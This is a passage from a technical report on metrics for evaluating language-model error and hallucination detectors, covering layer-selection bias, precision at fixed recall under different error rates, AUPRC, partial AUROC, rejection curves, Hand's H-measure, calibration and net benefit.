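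Another option is shrinkage, which pulls the winner's score towards the average of all configurations. The winner keeps a share of its lead equal to the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If the layers' true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noise not shared between layers has a standard deviation of 0.014, the winner keeps about two thirds of its lead. A layer at 0.76 in a sweep that averages 0.70 would then come down to 0.74. Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage lowers the top score too much when one option really is far ahead, as a middle layer may be when the sweep includes many useless early ones.

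Berman and colleagues' results favour simply picking the layer with the highest score on all the data, though how to score that layer is a separate question.

### What to report

A reader can judge a detector's headline AUROC if the report contains the following:

- **The number of configurations tried.** This covers layers, aggregations, classifiers, settings and directions of the score, including those that the researchers abandoned. For Di Cicco's probe it is 40.
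- **The selection rule and the data behind it.** The report should name the quantity that decided the choice, the answers used to compute it and the unit of splitting, such as the question or the passage.
- **The full layer curve.** In Di Cicco's separate sweep, the cross-validated AUROC stayed between 0.873 and 0.878 over all eight layers, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. In Yen's stricter comparison it was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28, and a single figure from that curve would mislead.
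- **The held-out AUROC with an interval.** The interval should reflect what would happen with new questions, not just new random splits, and the numbers of wrong and correct answers should stand next to it.
- **Baselines with the same tuning.** Every method should get the same splits, the same selection rule and a comparable search. In Robbani's study, the best of 1,024 attention heads led the best of 33 layer outputs by 0.07 for groups defined by education and income. When both went through the same held-out selection, the lead was 0.03.

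Equal tuning is fair only if it can improve the baseline. Di Cicco's baseline, a logistic regression on prompt length, had an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco searched the same regularisation strengths for the baseline as for the probe, but with a single input the strength changes only the size of the weight, not the ranking, so the search couldn't help. Di Cicco therefore also tried a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network on prompt length, each with its own search, and none scored above 0.657. Removing the linear effect of length from the activations lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842.

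## Measuring precision at a fixed recall

A detector can have a high, fairly measured AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. If a company must catch 80% of its model's wrong answers, it needs to know how many of the flags will be false alarms, which it can't work out from AUROC alone.

### The precision formula

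Take N answers with an error rate of p, and a threshold at which the detector has recall R and false positive rate F. There are pN wrong answers, and the detector flags pRN of them. It also flags (1 − p)FN of the correct ones. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total, and N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

For the first section's confusion table, the formula gives 0.175/(0.175 + 0.15) = 0.54, the same as counting the flags.

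The FPR at the required recall has to be measured on data, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. In this model, the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for correct answers and higher for wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.90 then puts the mean for wrong answers at 1.81. Catching 80% of the wrong answers requires a threshold of 0.97, which is 0.84 below their mean, and 16.6% of the correct answers also score above that threshold.

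With an error rate of 5%, 1,000 answers include 50 wrong ones. The detector catches 40 of them and also flags 158 correct answers, so its precision is 0.20. With an error rate of 1%, it catches 8 wrong answers and flags 164 correct ones, and precision falls to 0.05. The same calculation for other AUROCs, always at 80% recall, gives:

| AUROC | FPR | Precision, 30% wrong | Precision, 5% wrong | Precision, 1% wrong |
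|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

At this recall, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.81 for half its flags to be correct if 30% of answers are wrong, 0.965 if 5% are wrong, and 0.989 if 1% are wrong.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. At a 1% error rate and an AUROC of 0.90, a reviewer reads 172 flagged answers to find 8 errors. Without the detector, the reviewer would have to read about 800 randomly chosen answers to find that many.

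We can also write the formula as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × R / F

The left side is the number of true flags per false flag. A change in the error rate multiplies this number by the same factor for every detector, so it changes every detector's precision but not their order, as long as each keeps its recall and FPR. The order depends on R/F, which is 4.8 for the detector with an AUROC of 0.90.

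### Equal AUROC with different curves

The table assumes that wrong and correct answers have equally spread scores. Suppose instead that the wrong answers' scores have twice the standard deviation, and that their mean rises to 2.87, which keeps AUROC at 0.90:

| | Equal spread | Wrong answers twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| FPR at 80% recall | 0.17 | 0.12 |
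| FPR at 95% recall | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The second detector finds twice as many errors when false alarms must be very rare, but it is much worse when nearly every error has to be caught. The two ROC curves cross at a recall of about 0.85. With the wider spread, some wrong answers score far above almost all the correct ones, while others score well within the range of the correct ones. Detectors that measure disagreement between samples probably behave like this, since Darshan and colleagues found that such detectors easily catch errors that vary from sample to sample and mostly miss those the model repeats.

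Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, report recall at 10% FPR next to AUROC. They trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On their LongFact test set, each entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, so the figures describe entities and not whole answers. On the MATH problems, they scored the whole solution by its highest token. The LoRA probe is a probe trained together with small additions to the model's own weights. These results are for Llama-3.3-70B:

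| Test set | Detector | AUROC | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Entropy | 0.712 | 0.303 |
| LongFact | Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.392 |
| LongFact | Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| LongFact | LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.723 |
| MATH | Linear probe | 0.864 | 0.688 |
| MATH | LoRA probe | 0.875 | 0.648 |

Entropy and semantic entropy have almost the same AUROC on LongFact, but semantic entropy finds 39% of the invented entities and entropy only 30%. The equal-spread model predicts 31% for both. Its prediction for the LoRA probe, 72%, is nearly exact. On MATH, the LoRA probe has the higher AUROC but the lower recall, so the two measures rank the detectors differently.

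The difference can be larger. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) tested a score based on word overlap between sampled answers. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, the score had an AUROC of 0.867, the same as the linear probe on LongFact, but its recall at 10% FPR was 0.30, compared with 0.65 for the probe. A reader who sees only the AUROC therefore can't tell whether a detector finds 30% or 65% of the errors at that FPR. The tasks and labels differ, so these results don't show which detector is better.

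In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of running the same judge and found that the ROC curves crossed. The judge decides whether the supplied documents support an answer, either at once or after writing out its reasoning, and its score is the probability it assigns to the verdict "FAIL". Reasoning generally raised AUROC, but at FPRs below 1% the judge had higher recall without it. They attribute this to reasoning pushing the scores towards 0 and 1 even when the verdict is wrong. Some correct answers then score as high as the clearest hallucinations, and no threshold can separate them.

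The pattern has exceptions. On questions about COVID-19, the model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% at 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two runs raised recall to 79.2%, so an operator who can do both runs may not have to choose between them.

### Matching the metric to the use

Precision at a fixed recall suits human review because the operator can decide what share of the errors the reviewers must see. Precision then determines their workload, since they read 1/precision flagged answers for each error they find. At an AUROC of 0.90 and an error rate of 5%, 80% recall means reading about 20% of all answers. If the team can read only 5% of the answers, the operator should fix that share instead and measure the resulting recall.

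When a system automatically blocks or rewrites flagged answers, recall at a fixed FPR is the metric to use. Each false alarm spoils a good answer or, as Chegini and colleagues point out, triggers a needless second attempt that uses computing time and makes the user wait. The operator therefore caps the share of good answers affected and measures the share of errors the detector catches under that cap.

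A strict cap on the FPR can greatly reduce recall. At its default threshold, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge in the same paper caught 82.9% of hallucinations with an FPR of 17.3%. With the FPR held to 1%, its recall was 35.4%. The paper describes this drop as a collapse and attributes it to reasoning, but under the equal-spread model, any detector with that default operating point would have a recall of about 33% at 1% FPR. The comparison is rough because the judge's figures are averages over six datasets. Its recall at 1% FPR ranges from 3% to 57% on the individual datasets.

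FPR at 95% recall suits abstention where wrong answers do serious harm. The system replaces each flagged answer with "I don't know", so the FPR is the share of correct answers that users lose. If 30% of answers are wrong, the equal-spread detector in the earlier table lets through 41% of all answers at 95% recall, and 3.6% of those are wrong. The detector with the wider spread lets through only 25%, of which 6% are wrong.

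Obeso and colleagues tested abstention with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Without a detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model whenever the detector's score for a token crossed a threshold raised accuracy on the questions it still answered. But they estimate that reducing hallucinations meaningfully would also remove about half of the correct answers, which they judge impractical for real use.

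Recall at a fixed FPR and FPR at a fixed recall don't depend on the error rate, so they are better than precision for comparing results across datasets. Both measures came from other fields. FPR at 95% recall is standard in research on recognising inputs unlike the training data, and recall at a very low FPR is common in research on privacy attacks.

FPR at 95% recall also means something different if a paper treats correct answers as the positive class. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) seems to do this, since its precision-recall areas are highest where the models are mostly right. Its "FPR95" is then the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones. With errors as the positive class, as in this report, that is one minus the recall at 5% FPR.

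For Qwen1.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, their detector has a higher AUROC than a rival called Energy (0.745 against 0.737) but a worse FPR95 (81.1% against 73.0%). On this reading, their detector finds 19% of the wrong answers at 5% FPR, and Energy finds 27%.

### Precision measured on a benchmark

A published precision figure holds only for the error rate in the test data, and benchmarks often have a much higher error rate than real use would. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scores answers by their position along one direction in a model's activations and reports an AUROC of 0.693. At one threshold, the detector has a recall of 56.9% and an FPR of 29.7%. Its precision there is 85.2%, which seems high for such a weak detector.

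Most of that precision comes from the high share of wrong answers in the test set. Armstrong and colleagues scored all four options of each multiple-choice question, three of which were wrong, so flagging every option would have given a precision of 75%. With the same recall and FPR, precision would be 39% if 25% of answers were wrong and 9% if 5% were.

They calculated these operating points from normal curves fitted to the scores. On the same curves, a recall of 80% corresponds to an FPR of 56%, so precision would be 7% at an error rate of 5%. Some other rows of their table don't match the fitted curves. For example, at a threshold of 0.02, the curves give a recall of 72%, but the table lists 64.5%.

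*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how far off a precision figure can be when it is applied to data with a different share of positives. It applies one detector to three pools of data. One pool contained only positives, so every flag was correct and the precision of 1.00 was uninformative. In another, 82% of the items were positive and precision was 0.91. The average of these two precisions is 0.955, but in the third pool, where 10.5% of the items were positive, precision was 0.183. The formula predicted 0.177. That prediction used the third pool's own recall, so it tested only whether the calculated FPR of 0.361 held there.

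*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 0.076 at 2% prevalence. Changing only the mix of negatives moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

The most useful example for an operator concerns citations. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that check whether the references in a paper are real and accurate. Most of these tools are language models that return a verdict on each reference, so each has one operating point. About 54% of the references in the main test set were faulty. Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for papers submitted to a conference. The formula gives the last two columns:

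| Checker | Recall | FPR | Precision, 54% faulty | Precision, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.228 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 151 good ones. A person has to check every flag, because each one amounts to an accusation against a named author. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate largely determines whether a checker is usable.

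Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision in the table, but it misses more than half of the faulty references. A conference that needs 80% recall can't use it, and the best remaining precision is 0.11. Precision figures for different detectors are therefore comparable only at the same recall. A checker that Kim and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark reached a recall of 0.820 with an FPR of 0.051, which works out to a precision of 0.25. They present its result as an upper bound.

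### Setting the threshold and reporting the result

The threshold has to come from data that plays no part in the final score, for the same reason as the choice of layer:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the required recall and the range of error rates expected in use.
2. Set the threshold on the validation set so that the detector reaches the required recall there.
3. Apply this threshold to the test set without changing it. Report the recall and FPR it reaches, with the counts behind them.
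4. Put that recall and FPR into the formula with each expected error rate.
5. Attach an interval to every figure.

For step 2, suppose the validation set has 50 wrong answers and the target is 80%. The evaluator sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of their scores, which flags 41 of the 50. On new answers from the same source, the expected recall is 41/51, or 80.4%. A threshold chosen this way can still miss the target, because the true recall varies between validation sets with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. An operator who needs at least 80% recall should therefore set a higher target or collect more wrong answers.

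A cap on the FPR works the same way with correct answers. With 99 correct answers in the validation set, the detector keeps the expected FPR at or below 10% by flagging a new answer only if at most nine of the 99 score as high or higher. For a cap of 1%, the new answer must outscore all 99, and with fewer than 99 correct answers the rule could never flag anything. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use a version of the rule that combines several scores.

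Training data is a poor substitute for validation data when setting the threshold. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had its threshold set for 80% recall on the training data but reached only 68% on the test data. Reporting its test precision as precision "at 80% recall" would have been incorrect.

Some papers choose the threshold using the test data instead. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli did this for the four scores they compared with their own method, describing the results as the maximum each score can achieve. They also adjusted their own method to meet the 10% limit. This is reasonable for comparing ROC curves, but an operator who sets a threshold in advance should expect to miss either the target FPR or the reported recall.

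For steps 3 to 5, suppose the test set has 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, and the threshold flags 38 of the wrong answers and 24 of the correct ones. Recall is 0.76, slightly below the target, and the FPR is 0.16. Precision on the test set is 38/62, or 61%. At an error rate of 5%, the formula gives a precision of 20%, which is the figure to report to an operator who expects that rate.

The interval can be computed from R/F, which is 4.75. With TP true flags and FP false flags in the test set, the logarithm of R/F has a standard error of about

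√( (1 − R) / TP + (1 − F) / FP )

The standard error of ln(R/F) is 0.20 here, so the 95% interval for R/F runs from 3.2 to 7.1. This puts precision at a 5% error rate between 14% and 27%. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 24 false flags. If each question has several answers, it is better to bootstrap over whole questions and recompute recall, FPR and precision in each round.

Precision may be below 100% even when a test produces no false flags. If none of 150 correct answers is flagged, the true FPR could still be as high as 2%. With a recall of 0.76 and an error rate of 1%, precision could then be as low as 28%.

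Re-weighting corrects for a change in how many answers are wrong, but not for a change in the kind of answers. It assumes that recall and FPR stay the same in use, and in the citation study they often didn't. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the good references in the main test set, which were mostly from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of the good references from 2024 and 2025. Its training data ended too early to include many of the newer papers. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points.

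On the same test set, Claude Opus 4.7's FPR rose from 0.072 in May 2026 to 0.154 in September. Kim and colleagues attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted services they used to run the models. When errors are rare, doubling the FPR nearly halves precision. An operator therefore needs to grade a fresh sample from time to time, including some answers that the detector didn't flag, because flagged answers alone are enough to estimate precision but not recall.

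### The costs of a single operating point

These metrics are noisier than AUROC because they depend on a small part of the ROC curve. With 50 wrong and 150 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.03. In the equal-spread model, the FPR at exactly 80% recall is 0.166, with a standard error of about 0.06, more than a third of its value. At 1% FPR, the detector can flag at most one of the 150 correct answers, so the second-highest score among them sets the threshold at which recall is measured.

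Larger samples don't always solve this. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the word-overlap score on nearly 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They repeated the evaluation ten times, each time setting aside a different random sample of 1,000 correctly answered questions. AUROC was 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while recall at 10% FPR was 29.6% with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Many questions probably had nearly the same score close to the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold changed how all of them were classified.

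When estimating AUROC, evaluators usually have too few wrong answers, but measuring a false positive rate (FPR) of around 1% requires many correct ones. With 1,000 correct answers, an FPR of 1% means about ten false flags, so the standard error is still about a third of the FPR itself.

Wrong labels distort recall at a low FPR more than they distort AUROC. Suppose a detector scores every wrong answer above every correct one, but 2% of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, with scores typical of wrong answers. Its measured AUROC is still 0.99. But keeping the measured FPR at 1% requires a threshold that leaves half of the mislabelled answers unflagged. That threshold also misses half of the other wrong answers, so a perfect detector appears to have a recall of 50%. Labelling often misses errors in practice. When Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system, a language model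 with web search, on texts with planted errors, it missed 19% of them.

Another problem is that a detector with few distinct scores may have no usable threshold at a low FPR. If the score is a model's stated confidence and 5% of the correct answers get the top value, any threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least 5%, so recall at 1% FPR is zero. Chegini and colleagues saw this when they asked QwQ-32B to classify texts as safe or unsafe without reasoning. With stated confidence as the score, recall at 1% FPR was zero on five of nine datasets and averaged 10%. With the probability of the verdict as the score, it averaged 31%, although the two scores mostly ranked the texts alike, with an average rank correlation above 0.8.

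Reporting a single operating point also gives the evaluator another choice to make. Someone who computes recall at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR and publishes only the best result adds to the selection bias from choosing the layer and aggregation, and this bias is larger for noisier metrics. The intended use should determine the required recall and the expected error rate. If the use isn't known yet, the report can give the FPR at several recalls, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, so that readers can calculate precision for their own error rate.

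## Choosing among the other summary metrics

Precision at a fixed recall is the right metric when the evaluator knows how a detector will be used. Otherwise, researchers compare detectors with a summary metric, which averages performance over many thresholds. The common summary metrics differ mainly in which mistakes they weight most heavily.

Suppose a detector ranks ten answers, three of them wrong (W) and seven correct (C). From the highest score to the lowest, the order is C W W C C C C C C W. A correct answer sits directly above a wrong one in two places, at the top and at the bottom. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.57 to 0.62, because it corrects the order of one of the 21 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. On other metrics, the two swaps have very different effects.

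### Area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under it. It is usually computed as average precision, the mean of the precision at each wrong answer. In the ranking above, the wrong answers are in places 2, 3 and 10, where precision is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/10, so AUPRC is 0.49. Swapping the answers in places 1 and 2 raises it to 0.66, but swapping those in places 9 and 10 raises it only to 0.50.

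Joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines can overstate the area under it. The worst case is a detector that gives every answer the same score. Its AUPRC should equal the error rate, but Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that straight lines give (1 + error rate) / 2. At an error rate of 5%, that is 0.525 instead of 0.05.

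The chance level of AUPRC is the error rate, so some researchers divide AUPRC by the error rate. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* for probes that detect faulty tool calls, the instructions a model writes to run an outside program. For most of the models they analysed, the probes had a normalised AUPRC above 3.5 and an AUROC above 0.80 across most layers.

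Normalised values still aren't comparable across error rates, because a perfect detector scores one divided by the error rate, which is 2 when half the calls are faulty and 10 when a tenth are. Yeats and colleagues found that normalised AUPRC was about 2 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for models with about 8 billion, but the larger models also made fewer errors, 11.3% on average against 14.6%. In the equal-spread model of the previous section, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would have a normalised AUPRC of 4.4 at the lower error rate and 3.8 at the higher one. The difference in error rates therefore explains part of the gap, though AUROC was also about 0.06 higher for the larger models.

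### Whether AUPRC is better for rare errors

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 424 publications claiming that AUPRC is a better metric than AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other. Of these, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The source they cite most often says that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, which is a claim about the curve, not the area under it.

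Their first theorem compares the two areas directly. Let t run over the scores of the wrong answers, let S(t) be the share of all answers that score above t, and let p be the error rate. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of FPR(t) / S(t)

The second line rearranges the precision formula, because (1 − p) × FPR(t) / S(t) is the share of flagged answers that are false alarms, or one minus precision.

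AUROC therefore weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC weights them by the inverse of the share of answers flagged. A false positive at a threshold that flags 1% of answers counts a hundred times as much as one at a threshold that flags everything. By the paper's second theorem, correcting any wrongly ordered neighbouring pair raises AUROC by the same amount but raises AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores, as in the ten-answer ranking.

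McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used, not on how rare the errors are. They favor AUPRC when only the highest-scoring items lead to action and false alarms have serious consequences, as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when the use is not yet known, and also when missed errors are the main concern, because AUPRC gives little weight to the low-scoring errors that a detector is most likely to miss. However, AUROC gives those errors no extra weight, so FPR at 95% recall is a more direct measure when missed errors matter most.

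The error rate does affect how strongly AUPRC favours the top of the ranking. For the equal-spread detector with an AUROC of 0.90, if 30% of answers are wrong, a false positive at the threshold that catches 10% of the errors weighs about 16 times as much as one at the threshold that catches 90%. If 1% of answers are wrong, it weighs about 150 times as much. Someone who switches to AUPRC because errors are rare is therefore also choosing a metric that gives little weight to anything below the top of the ranking.

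Another common argument is that AUROC looks too good when errors are rare. McDermott and colleagues accept that this can mislead readers, but reply that when comparing detectors, what matters is which improvements a metric rewards, not how high its values are. They are right about comparisons, but a reader who wants to know whether a detector is usable still needs its precision. AUPRC is a poor substitute for precision because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

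### Groups with different error rates

AUPRC also tends to favour groups in which errors are common. The third theorem applies to two groups and a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities for the group with fewer errors. As that group's error rate approaches zero, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group.

McDermott and colleagues tested this with simulated scores for two groups, in which 5% and 1% of items were positive. At each of 25 steps, they shuffled the scores slightly in 15 random ways and kept the version with the best AUROC or AUPRC across both groups combined. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the effect was mild. Results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates, but the effect grew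 as the difference between the rates increased.

The same thing could happen when an evaluator uses pooled AUPRC on RAGTruth to choose a probe's layer. Business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than summaries, so pooled AUPRC would favour a layer that works on the descriptions, even if it does badly on the summaries. Computing AUPRC separately for each task avoids this.

### Partial AUROC

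Partial AUROC is the area under part of the ROC curve, usually the part below a maximum FPR. Dividing the area by that maximum gives the average recall over the range. With a maximum of 10%, this average is the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct answer drawn from the top-scoring 10% of correct answers.

The previous section compared two detectors with an AUROC of 0.90. Right and wrong answers had equally spread scores in the first, while wrong answers' scores were twice as spread out in the second. Partial AUROC distinguishes the two, because their average recalls below an FPR of 10% are 0.53 and 0.71 respectively. Like AUPRC, partial AUROC emphasises the top of the ranking, but it doesn't change with the error rate.

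Cutting the curve has three drawbacks. First, it ignores most of the data. With 150 correct answers and a limit of 10%, only the 15 highest-scoring correct answers affect the result, so it is noisier than the full AUROC. Second, the evaluator has to choose the limit, and if two curves cross, that choice can change which detector scores higher. Third, the scale is different. Random scores have an average recall of 0.05 below an FPR of 10%, but some software rescales the result so that chance is 0.5 again, which turns the 0.53 above into 0.75. A paper should specify which version it reports.

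### Accuracy after withholding doubtful answers

When a system withholds its most doubtful answers, the quality-retention curve shows how much better the remaining ones are. It plots the average quality of the retained answers against the share retained. If each answer is either right or wrong, average quality is accuracy.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) summarises the curve. It compares the area under the detector's curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle, which always removes the worst answers first:

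PRR = (detector's area − random area) / (oracle's area − random area)

Suppose the order of five answers, from most to least doubtful, is W C W C C. Keeping all five gives an accuracy of 0.60. Removing one answer at a time from the doubtful end gives 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. The mean of the five values is 0.803. The oracle removes both wrong answers first, which gives 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.87. Random rejection stays at 0.60 on average. PRR is 0.203/0.27 = 0.75, so the detector achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over random rejection.

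PRR gives most weight to errors among the answers the detector rates most reliable, because these stay in the retained set longest and raise its error rate most when few other answers are left. In the ten-answer ranking, swapping the top pair raises PRR only from −0.20 to −0.16, while swapping the bottom pair raises it to 0.22. AUPRC increased more when the top pair was swapped. The weight on very small retained sets also makes PRR noisy, and a system that answers only 5% of questions is seldom useful, so some researchers compute PRR only up to a rejection rate of 50%.

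PRR has the advantage that it can use graded quality scores without a cut-off. Agnimo and colleagues scored long answers between 0 and 1 by the number and share of their claims that were supported. To compute AUROC, they had to pick a cut-off below which an answer counted as wrong. For Llama-2-13B with a cut-off of 0.5, the sum of token scores had a slightly higher AUROC than semantic entropy, at 0.589 to 0.577. With a cut-off of 0.7, semantic entropy led by 0.678 to 0.566, although only 26 of 1,999 answers then counted as correct.

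A related measure, the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), omits the comparison with random rejection and the oracle, so it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the detector's quality. In the five-answer example, AURAC is 0.80, but a useless detector would score 0.60. On a model that is right 90% of the time, a useless detector would score 0.90.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, report accuracy, AUROC and AURAC together, which helps separate the effect of better answers from that of better detection. They had several models answer each question and vote, and used the models' disagreement as the detector's score. For teams of strong, evenly matched models, AURAC was on average 2.8% higher than the best single member's. Accuracy was 1.3% higher and AUROC 1.8% higher, so better answers and better detection both appear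 to have contributed to the gain in AURAC.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) raises a different objection to AUROC, arguing that it is incoherent as an average over misclassification costs because it implicitly weights those costs differently for different classifiers.

Let c be the weight on missing a wrong answer and 1 − c the weight on a false alarm. With c = 0.8, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold with recall R and false positive rate F, the loss is

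c × p × (1 − R) + (1 − c) × (1 − p) × F

The best policy is to flag an answer when its chance of being wrong is above 1 − c, which is 20% in this case. If c is unknown, an evaluator can compute the lowest possible loss for each value of c and average the results, but must first decide how much weight to give each value.

Hand shows that AUROC corresponds to one such average, in which each threshold counts in proportion to how many answers score there. Each threshold is the best one for some value of c, so the weight each cost receives depends on the detector's scores. Suppose a weak detector sorts answers into groups whose chances of error range from 25% to 35%. Its AUROC then reflects situations in which a miss is 1.9 to 3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a strong detector sorts answers into two groups with 2% and 95% chances of error, its AUROC reflects situations in which a miss is either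 49 times or one nineteenth as bad as a false alarm. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the height of the person being measured.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same cost weights to every detector. The default weights follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. Centring the weights on equal costs is an odd choice when errors are rare and serious. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) later proposed a different default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*. Hand recommends that researchers who have a view about the costs use their own weights and also report the result with the default weights.

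Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on the operator always choosing the best threshold for the costs. In practice, the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen answer and give all values of c equal weight. On a scale where equal costs give the ordinary share of mistakes, the expected loss is then

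2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC) + (p² + (1 − p)²) / 2

The cost weights are now the same for every detector, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. This makes AUROC coherent, but it assumes a very careless operator. With an error rate of 30%, even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 0.29, compared with 0.30 for flagging nothing. Real operators choose thresholds better than that, though not as well as Hand assumes. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later extended the approach by matching the method of choosing thresholds to what the operator knows, then comparing models by their expected loss under that method.

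Flach and colleagues also note that the objection doesn't apply when AUROC is read as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, because that probability doesn't depend on costs. Someone who uses AUROC only to describe ranking can therefore keep using it. Hand's warning matters more when a paper treats a higher AUROC as proof of lower losses in use, especially if the ROC curves cross. He cites an earlier comparison of classifiers in which only one of the ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

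### Ranking and calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of errors, so that about 30% of answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong. AUROC, AUPRC and PRR can't measure calibration, because they depend only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every answer a score equal to the overall error rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Calibration matters if users see the score as a probability or if the operator wants to set a threshold directly from how harmful missed errors are relative to false alarms. An evaluator can check calibration by grouping answers into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share of its answers that are wrong. A strictly increasing correction fitted on validation data can improve calibration without changing the ranking.

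A detector calibrated at one error rate is not calibrated at another. Suppose a detector is calibrated on data in which 30% of answers are wrong, and the operator uses it on data in which 5% are wrong. If the score distributions for correct answers and wrong answers stay the same, AUROC doesn't change, but an answer with a score of 0.5 has an 11% chance of being wrong instead of 50%.

### Net benefit

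If the operator can say how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one error, net benefit gives a direct answer. It is the number of errors caught minus the number of false alarms, with the false alarms converted into the same unit, all divided by the number of answers:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / N

If catching one error is worth four false alarms, w is 1/4. This value corresponds to flagging answers with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

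The first section described two thresholds for a detector on 200 answers, 50 of them wrong. The stricter one flags 35 wrong and 30 correct answers, and the looser one flags 45 wrong and 75 correct answers. Their net benefits are:

| Policy | One error worth 4 false alarms | One error worth 9 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Looser threshold | 0.131 | 0.183 |
| Flag every answer | 0.063 | 0.167 |
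| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.138 is equivalent to catching 13.8 errors per 100 answers with no false alarms. When catching an error is worth nine false alarms, the stricter threshold does worse than flagging everything, and a reader couldn't tell this from its recall and FPR alone.

Net benefit depends on the error rate, so the evaluator should calculate it for the rate expected in use. If 5% of answers are wrong and missing an error is as bad as raising four false alarms, the stricter threshold has a net benefit of −0.013, which means the operator would be better off with no detector than with one set at that threshold.

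If the operator can give only a range of costs, a decision curve can compare the detectors by plotting each one's net benefit over that range, along with the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing. If one detector is best over the whole range, the choice doesn't depend on the exact costs.

### How far the metrics agree in practice

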